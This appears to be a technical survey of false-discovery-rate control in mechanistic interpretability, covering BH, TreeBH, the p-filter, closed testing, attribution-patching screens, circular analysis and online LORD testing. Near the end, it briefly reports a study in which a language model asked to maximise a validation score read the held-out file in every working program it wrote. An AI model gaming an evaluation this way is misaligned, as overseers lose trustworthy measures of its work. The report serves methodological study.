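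The measure of average importance has the opposite bias. For each group, it is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's drop in accuracy and μ is the average drop for its random groups. If half the groups had x = 0 and half had x = 2μ, they would be as important as random groups on average, but the measure would average 0.67 instead of 1. Some of the low averages in the study could therefore come from variation alone.

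Redundant neurons may also end up in the same cluster. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy doesn't explain all their results, partly because clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activations. They also compared networks trained without regularisation to networks trained with it, since regularisation tends to create redundancy. That comparison is hard to rely on because their appendix has identical numbers for the unregularised networks in two tables that should describe different experiments. But for a causal search, it is an advantage to have redundant neurons in one group.

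Later studies also compared groups with random ones, including Shi and colleagues' tests of circuits and Wessel's patching of selected heads. Those studies chose their groups by searching for a particular behaviour, whereas Hod and colleagues formed theirs without looking at the effects.

### Why a good list of neurons can give a bad list of layers

Suppose a search finds 100 neurons, of which 95 have real effects and are all in two layers. The other five are false discoveries in five other layers, one in each. Only 5% of the discovered neurons are false discoveries, but if the researcher reports every layer that contains one of the 100 neurons, five of the seven layers (71%) are false discoveries. Controlling the FDR among neurons doesn't control it among layers, because false discoveries tend to be spread over more layers than real effects are.

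Barber and Ramdas (2015), in *The p-filter*, simulated 1,000 tests in 100 groups, with all 55 real effects in ten of the groups. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the false discovery rate for single tests at its target but selected many groups that contained no real effect.

### From layers to heads to neurons

To make claims at several levels, a researcher can test the layers first, then test the units inside only those layers that pass. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) call their version *TreeBH* in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*. In GPT-2 small, each head computes 64 numbers at every token position, or 9,216 across all heads, and these can be treated as neurons at the lowest level.

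1. Compute a p-value for each neuron, each head and each layer.
2. Run BH on the 12 layers at level q.
3. In each layer that passes, run BH on its 12 heads at q times the share of layers that passed.
4. In each head that passes, run BH on its 64 neurons at the level used for that head's layer, times the share of heads in the layer that passed.

If q is 5% and three of the 12 layers pass, the researcher tests the heads in those layers at 5% × 3/12 = 1.25%. If four of the 12 heads in one layer pass, the researcher tests the neurons in those heads at 1.25% × 4/12 = 0.42%. The levels become stricter because the researcher has selected the most promising groups, and some of them may look promising partly by chance.

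The p-value for a group can come from the *Simes test*, which combines the p-values of its k members:

Simes p-value = smallest value of k × p₍ⱼ₎/j

where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest. If the three smallest p-values among 12 heads are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.1, the candidates are 0.048, 0.036 and 0.036, so the layer's p-value is 0.036. The Simes p-value is at most q exactly when BH at level q would find something in the group.

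TreeBH controls a different error rate at each level. For layers, it is the ordinary FDR. For heads, it is the expected value of the false discovery proportion within each selected layer, averaged over those layers. For neurons, it is the expected value of the proportion within each selected head, averaged first over the selected heads in each layer and then over the selected layers. A layer with two discoveries therefore counts as much as a layer with ten, so the FDR for all the heads pooled together can be higher than q.

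Barber and Ramdas note that the proof for a two-level procedure of this kind assumes that tests in different groups are independent. This assumption fails for heads in different layers because they are tested on the same prompts. Bogomolov and colleagues found in simulations that TreeBH controlled its error rates under several kinds of dependence, and also give a modified version that is valid under any dependence.

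A Simes p-value can't detect redundancy, because it uses only the effects of single units. TreeBH accepts any valid p-value, so the researcher can test a layer by ablating all of it. The layer's null hypothesis then has to be that no intervention on any combination of its heads has an effect. TreeBH may detect an effect for the layer but for none of its heads, which suggests that the heads are redundant or that each has only a small effect.

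### The p-filter

Running BH once on the heads and once on the layers would be simpler, but the two lists of discoveries can contradict each other. The example here has four layers of three heads, with q set at 20% so that the example can stay small.

| Layer | p-values of its heads | Simes p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.06, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.18 |
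| 4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 |

BH on the 12 heads selects seven, including the head in layer 3 with p = 0.06. BH on the four layers selects only layers 1 and 2. The researcher can't simply delete the head in layer 3, because removing heads from a list selected by BH can raise its FDR.

Barber and Ramdas's *p-filter* chooses a threshold for heads and another for layers. A head is a discovery if its own p-value passes the first and its layer's Simes p-value passes the second. The thresholds are as high as possible while meeting both conditions:

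number of heads × head threshold / heads discovered ≤ q

number of layers × layer threshold / layers containing a discovery ≤ q

The researcher starts with both thresholds at q and lowers each in turn until nothing changes. In the example, the head threshold first falls to 7 × 0.2/12 = 0.117, which keeps all seven heads. The layer threshold then falls to 2 × 0.2/4 = 0.1, which removes layer 3 and leaves six heads. With six heads, the head threshold falls to 0.1, which removes the head with p = 0.11 in layer 1. The remaining five heads meet both conditions.

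The p-filter controls the FDR for heads and for layers at the same time, as long as the p-values satisfy PRDS. It never finds more units than BH at the same level, but in Barber and Ramdas's simulation it lost very little power. It also works with groupings that cut across each other, so a researcher could control the FDR for heads, layers, and clusters of heads that are active together across layers. TreeBH can't use such groupings because each of its groups has to fit inside a single larger one.

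### Groups chosen after seeing the results

TreeBH and the p-filter require the researcher to choose the groups in advance. *Closed testing* lets the researcher choose a group after seeing the results, and gives a lower limit on how many of the group's units have real effects.

The null hypothesis for a set of units is that none of them has an effect. The researcher tests every possible set at the 5% level and rejects a set only if the tests also reject every larger set that contains it. A mistake can happen only if the test rejects the set of all the units that truly have no effect. That is a single test with a 5% error rate, so there is a 95% chance that all the conclusions are correct.

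Suppose heads A, B and C have p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.5, and the researcher uses the Simes test.

| Set | Simes p-value | At most 0.05? | Rejected after checking larger sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.045 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| A, C | 0.06 | No | No |
| B, C | 0.06 | No | No |
| A | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.5 | No | No |

The set of A and B is rejected, but neither head is rejected alone, because the test did not reject the sets that pair each of them with C. The researcher can be 95% confident that at least one of A and B has an effect, but can't say which. Holm's procedure would report no heads, and BH at 5% would report both A and B.

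*All-resolutions inference* applies closed testing to brain images. A significant cluster shows only that at least one voxel in it has an effect, which is less informative when the cluster is larger. With all-resolutions inference, a researcher can get a lower limit on the number of active voxels in any cluster, and then in any part of that cluster.

Organ and colleagues warn that closed testing is infeasible even for moderate numbers of hypotheses, because it requires testing every subset. The Simes test allows a shortcut:

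1. Start with all the units and remove the one with the smallest p-value, then the next smallest, until the Simes test at 5% no longer rejects the units that remain. Call their number h.
2. For any group, and for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, count the group's units with p ≤ u × 0.05/h and subtract u − 1.
3. The largest result, or zero if none is positive, is the 95% lower limit on how many units in the group have effects.

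In the example, the Simes test rejects the group of all three heads but not the group of B and C, so h is 2. For the group of A and B, neither p-value is below 0.025, but both are below 0.05, so the limit is 2 − 1 = 1, as in the table.

The method helps most when effects are spread across many units. Suppose all 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have p = 0.001 and the other 132 heads have p-values spread evenly from 0.02 to 1. None of the 12 is significant after a Bonferroni correction. But h is 134, all 12 heads have p-values below 3 × 0.05/134 = 0.0011, and the lower limit is 12 − 2 = 10. The researcher can be 95% confident that at least ten of the 12 heads have effects, but cannot identify any particular head that does.

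The method gives weaker results for the earlier list with ten small p-values, where h is 140 and the limit for the eight heads that BH found is four. Those four are the heads that Holm's procedure had already identified, and the limit for the other four as a group is zero.

The Simes test can be invalid under some kinds of dependence, but closed testing needs it to be valid only for the set of units without effects. Positive dependence among those units is enough. A researcher who doubts that the dependence is positive can use a sign-flip test for each set instead, but the shortcut above then no longer applies.

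The shortcut also relies on single-unit effects, so it can't detect redundant heads any better than the Simes test can. For a few suspected heads, the researcher can ablate every combination instead. Five heads have only 31 non-empty subsets, so on 500 prompts this takes 15,500 runs of the model.

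## Screening, confirming and replicating

Patching every unit becomes impractical in a large model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024). Researchers therefore often screen the units with a cheap estimate called *attribution patching* and then patch only those with the highest scores. For each unit,

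estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the units, so two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt are enough to estimate the effect of every unit, however many there are.

### Which units the screen misses

The estimate assumes the network is linear, so it fails where the network's response curves sharply. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and a patch lowers the first token's score from 6 to 0 while the second token's score stays at 0. The attention on the first token falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The attention curve is almost flat at a score of 6, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 0.015, about 1/34 of the actual drop.

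An important unit can also score low because its effects cancel. If a unit raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, addresses both problems. It recalculates the attention weights exactly before using the gradient, and it repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at each layer in turn, so that the two effects don't cancel in every estimate.

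*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order term to the estimate. The size of this term relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is about 3, so it correctly flags the unit. The corrected estimate is still only 0.06, but splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.49, close to the true 0.498. Correcting one unit takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching it takes a single forward pass and gives the exact answer, so patching seems the better choice for a short list of doubtful units.

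Neither improvement guarantees that the screen has caught everything. Kramár and colleagues therefore also put an upper limit on the effect of any unit that it missed:

1. Set aside the units with the highest scores. From the rest, draw a random subset and patch all of its members together.
2. Repeat this many times with new subsets and prompts.
3. For each unit, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
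4. For each unit, test the null hypothesis that its effect is at least θ in size, and record the largest p-value of any unit.
5. Find the smallest θ for which that largest p-value is below 0.05.

The researcher can then be 95% confident that no missed unit has an effect larger than θ. The tests don't need a Bonferroni correction, because the researcher draws this conclusion only if every test rejects. If some unit has a larger effect, its test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting.

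With many units, noise limits how low the bound can go. If 30,000 missed units have no effect and each difference has a standard error of 0.02 logits, the largest difference will be about 0.085 by chance, and the bound will be about 0.12. Kramár and colleagues tried the method after setting aside the top 1,024 units. On a single pair of prompts, the method found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a larger set of prompts, where the screen had missed no large effects, the bound kept falling as they took more samples.

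The method assumes that effects roughly add up when several units change together. If two missed units can compensate for each other, their effect shows mainly when both change. Few random subsets will contain both, so the bound can be low even though the pair matters.

### Testing units on the prompts that selected them

Kramár and colleagues worry less about false positives, because patching the top units shows which of them have little effect. But it shows this only for the prompts in the sample. To draw conclusions about all prompts of that kind, a researcher has to patch the units on prompts that were not used in the screen.

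Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has an effect. A researcher screens them, keeps the top ten, and patches those ten on the same prompts. They use one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, so a head passes at p < 0.005. If the screen ranks the heads in the same order as patching would, the top ten are those that happened to do best on these prompts, and at least one passes whenever any of the 144 heads has p < 0.005. If the tests are independent, the FWER is therefore about 51%, rather than the 5% the researcher expects.

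The one exception is a screen like that of Kramár and colleagues, who score a unit by the average *size* of its estimated effect on each prompt. Reversing the signs of the effects doesn't change this score, so if a null unit's effects are symmetric about zero, its score doesn't indicate whether its average effect will be high or low. A sign-flip test on the same prompts is therefore valid for the units that passed the screen. It is no longer valid if the effects are skewed, or if the researcher ranks units by the size of their average effect instead.

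Brain imaging researchers argued over the same mistake in 2009. Vul and colleagues criticised studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and traits such as personality. Many of these studies had selected voxels that correlated with the trait, then reported the average correlation in those voxels. With 20 people, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.68 to reach p < 0.001, so the reported correlation will be high even if the true one is modest. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called the general problem *circular analysis*, or double dipping.

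Defenders of the studies replied that many of them had corrected their thresholds for the whole brain. If so, the correlations probably existed, and only their reported size was wrong. Both sides had a point, because correcting for all the tests keeps the p-values valid without correcting the effect sizes.

Suppose a head's true effect is 0.15 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. On 100 prompts, it passes a one-sided test corrected for 144 heads about 35% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect averages 0.20 logits, a third too high, because it passes only when the measurement happens to be above the true effect. On 200 prompts, it passes 80% of the time, and its measured effect in those cases averages 0.16 logits.

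The inflated estimate can then make the next study too small. A researcher who believes the effect is 0.20 logits will calculate that 38 new prompts give an 80% chance of confirming it at p < 0.05, but the real chance is about 58%.

### Screening on one set and testing on another

The remedy is to screen on one set of prompts and test on another. The second set had no influence on which units the researcher chose, so its p-values are valid and the screen does not inflate its effect sizes. The researcher only has to correct for the units they kept. If they kept 20, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, whether the screen covered 144 units or a million.

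If prompts share templates, all the prompts from one template have to be in the same set. Otherwise a quirk of that template could make a head pass both the screen and the test.

The researcher can also test each unit on its own new prompts. If the researcher draws them independently, the tests are independent and satisfy the original conditions for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With separate prompts, patching takes about three times as many runs, because each prompt needs its own clean and corrupted runs. Units are also harder to compare.

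Splitting the prompts isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts and enough compute to patch all 144 heads on all of them. A head with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations then has an 80% chance of passing a test corrected for 144 comparisons. If the researcher instead screens on 100 prompts, keeps 20 heads and tests those on the other 100, the chance falls to about 56%. When there is enough compute to patch every head on every prompt, it's better to use all the prompts, correct for all the tests, and run a few hundred new prompts later to measure the effects of the heads that pass.

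### How many prompts a test needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a one-sided test with 80% power, the number of independent prompts is

n = ((z + 0.84) / d)²

where z is the threshold in standard errors and d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation between prompts. The 0.84 is there because a bell curve has 80% of its area above −0.84. The table uses d = 0.3, which is the head with an effect of 0.15 logits.

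| Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold | z | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 69 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2.81 | 148 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 190 |
| 144 | 0.00035 | 3.39 | 200 |
| 32,768 | 0.0000015 | 4.67 | 337 |

A family of 32,768 latents is 228 times as large as a family of 144 heads, but it needs only about 69% more prompts. Correcting for many tests is therefore practical when prompts are plentiful. Detecting small effects takes many more prompts, because halving d quadruples every number in the last column. Shared templates also increase these numbers.

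A screen, like a knockoff filter, mainly saves computation. Patching 100 latents that passed the screen takes 19,000 runs on 190 prompts, whereas patching all 32,768 on 337 prompts takes about 11 million.

### Analysis choices that act as extra tests

A researcher can also enlarge the family of tests without noticing. Suppose they try two output measures, three replacement values and two ways of corrupting the prompt, then report the combination with the clearest result. They have run 12 versions of a search over 144 heads, or 1,728 tests.

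Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, gives a rare count of such choices. Bektursun took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a language model, and kept their 192 attention heads unchanged. Small trainable layers were added before and after them to perform four tasks on strings of bits, such as copying and addition. Bektursun then removed each head in turn to see which mattered, and separately scored how strongly each head attends to matching words in English sentences. The paper highlights four heads that were among the two most important for some task and also among the 38 with the highest matching scores. The chance that four random heads would all be in the top 38 of 192 is 0.0013.

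Bektursun then shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times, allowing for other scores and cutoffs that the study might have used.

| Choices counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| One score, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| Best of three scores, top 38 | 0.0013 |
| One score, best of top 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| Best of three scores and three cutoffs | 0.0133 |

The second row is puzzling, because three separate rankings should give up to three times as many chances. The last row is about as expected, because the chance that all four heads are in the top 50 is 0.0042, and using three scores can at most triple that.

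A more serious problem is that each of five heads was among the two most important for some task, but one of the five ranked only 114th for matching words. Bektursun reports this, and gives p = 0.006 for at least four of the five ranking within the cutoff. That figure doesn't allow for the choice of score or cutoff. With three scores and a cutoff of 50, the p-value could be as high as 0.05. The study scored the heads in eight ways, and counting all eight would raise the limit to about 0.14. Bektursun says the cutoff of 38 was fixed in advance. If it was, the limits are 0.017 for three scores and 0.046 for eight. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be at p = 0.0013, and how much weaker depends on which alternatives Bektursun would have reported.

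In a more direct follow-up experiment, Bektursun connected a layer of the model to a simulated robot task and removed one of the four heads from the trained system. The success rate fell from 63% to 10%. Removing a control head from the same layer lowered it only to 47%, so the drop was 3.2 times as large for the tested head. Over five training runs, this ratio averaged 1.8 (p = 0.039). The average may be smaller because the first result was partly luck, but the runs varied so much that it is hard to tell.

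The simplest protection is to write down the measure, replacement value, cutoff and comparison before looking at the test prompts. A researcher can try anything on the screening prompts.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data or method changes. They used EAP-IG, a popular method that applies attribution patching to the edges between components and averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts. They ran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, completing a date range, and making a verb agree with its subject.

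They compared two circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. They also measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model. An earlier version of the study reports these averages.

| What changed | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
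|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges if their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 88% if it is 0.79. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because two resampled sets should differ about as much as two new sets of the same size. The data sets may have differed in size or variety. The last row probably isn't comparable either, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb agreement prompts.

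Changing the method had a larger effect. On the Mary and John sentences, seven variants gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for one Llama model, and one variant's circuit shared only one edge with the median circuit. But each circuit's output differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that these poor circuits differed from one another. The date task is stronger evidence of instability, because two variants with almost the same error, about 20%, found circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three edges in common.

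Instability doesn't prove that the edges are false discoveries. Suppose two edges have true scores of 0.10 and 0.11, each measured with a standard error of 0.02, and the circuit has room for only one. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will score higher about 36% of the time, although both edges matter. A stable result can also be misleading, as with Balogh's head, whose false alarms tracked the length of the text.

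Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't replace testing on new prompts. If a head with no effect happens to have a z-score of 4 in the original sample, its z-scores across resamples will also centre on 4, and it will pass a threshold of 3.39 in about 73% of the resamples.

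### What replication means for a network

In genetics, many early reports that linked one gene to a disease came from small samples and were not replicated in later ones. So geneticists now generally look for an association that passes the genome-wide threshold and then appears again in the same direction in an independent group of people. The second study tests only the variants that passed the first, so it can use a much less strict threshold.

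An interpretability researcher can copy this design with new prompts, which cost far less than recruiting thousands of people. New templates are a harder test than new names in old templates, because the result must then hold for different wording.

Replicating a result in a second network is harder. A genetic variant is at the same place in everyone's genome, but head 9 in layer 9 of one network doesn't correspond to any particular head in another, even if the two networks differ only in their random starting weights. The researcher can therefore test only whether the second network has a head that does the same job, and finding one requires another search, with a new family of tests that needs its own correction.

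### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it can set a threshold, so it doesn't suit an automated research agent that uses each test result to choose its next hypothesis. *Online* procedures give a decision on each hypothesis as it arrives and still control the FDR over the whole sequence.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds a system for such agents around a procedure called LORD. It works like a budget. The researcher starts with a small amount W₀, spends some of it on every test, and earns more with each discovery. For an FDR level of q, the threshold for test t is

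γₜ × W₀ + (q − W₀) × Σ γₜ₋ₛ

where the sum runs over the times s of all earlier discoveries. The weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on add up to 1 and get smaller, so a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one. Sargsyan illustrates this with q = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
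| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first weight is 0.0535, so the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. The discovery then adds 0.0535 × 0.045 = 0.0024 to the second threshold.

Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them real. Testing each at p < 0.05 found 64% of the real effects, but 41% of the discoveries were false. LORD found 29% of the real effects, with an FDR of 1.1%. With the same distribution of p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would find about 40% of the effects and Bonferroni about 20%. LORD finds fewer effects than Benjamini-Hochberg because it decides on each hypothesis before all the results are in.

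LORD's guarantee requires the p-value of each true null hypothesis to be valid and independent of the other p-values. An agent that keeps testing on the same prompts breaks this condition, because it chooses new hypotheses after seeing how earlier ones did on those prompts. Sargsyan's system therefore gives every hypothesis its own held-out data. An agent may also read the held-out data when it shouldn't. Sargsyan told a language model to maximise its validation score and gave it the location of the held-out file, and every working program it wrote read the file. None could do so inside a sandbox that didn't contain the file.

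### Measuring how many discoveries are false

All these guarantees rest on assumptions, so it's worth checking how many discoveries are false in practice. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this for AI agents that search for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as drawing mostly cats of one colour. The agents face the same problem of picking striking results from many candidates, although they don't intervene on units.

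Nobody has a list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tested each claimed pattern again on 100 new queries. They used the new p-values to estimate the FDR, mainly with the method that Storey and Tibshirani use for genes. Without statistical tests, at least 40% of the agents' discoveries were false. Madras and colleagues then let the agents explore half of the queries and tested the results on the other half with e-BH. This lowered the FDR to about the 10% target but also lost 36% of the true discoveries.

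A researcher can check a list of units in the same way. If a fraction f of the list is false, and a retest at p < 0.05 has 80% power for the real effects, the share that passes should be

0.8 × (1 − f) + 0.05 × f

Suppose 45 of 60 latents, or 75%, pass the retest. Solving for f gives about 7%. With only 60 latents, this estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it can detect a very high f but can't distinguish 5% from 15%.

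Researchers can count false discoveries more directly in networks with known circuits. They run the whole procedure, from screen to final correction, and calculate the proportion of discoveries that are outside the circuit. The average of this proportion over many sets of prompts estimates the FDR. In a related but narrower check, Shi and colleagues used two compiled Tracr circuits to confirm that their tests accept a correct circuit.

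Compiled networks can be too easy for this purpose. If a head outside the circuit contributes exactly zero on every prompt, it has no random error and can't become a false positive. A better test network has realistic noise in the units that don't matter. One option is to train an ordinary transformer so that chosen units carry out known steps and the others have no effect on average.

Researchers can also test the procedure on a real network, using a very large sample to estimate the true effects. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 20,000 independent prompts takes 2.9 million runs. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, the standard error of its average effect is about 0.0035 logits. The researcher treats these averages as the truth and counts a head as null if its effect is below a chosen margin. The researcher then draws 1,000 random samples of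 200 prompts, runs the full procedure on each, and records the share of discoveries that are false. The samples keep the skewed effects and correlations of the real network, which a simulation might leave out.

Yang, Wessel and Pandey searched networks whose true circuits nobody knows, and none of them ran a check of this kind, so it is unknown what proportion of their discoveries were false.
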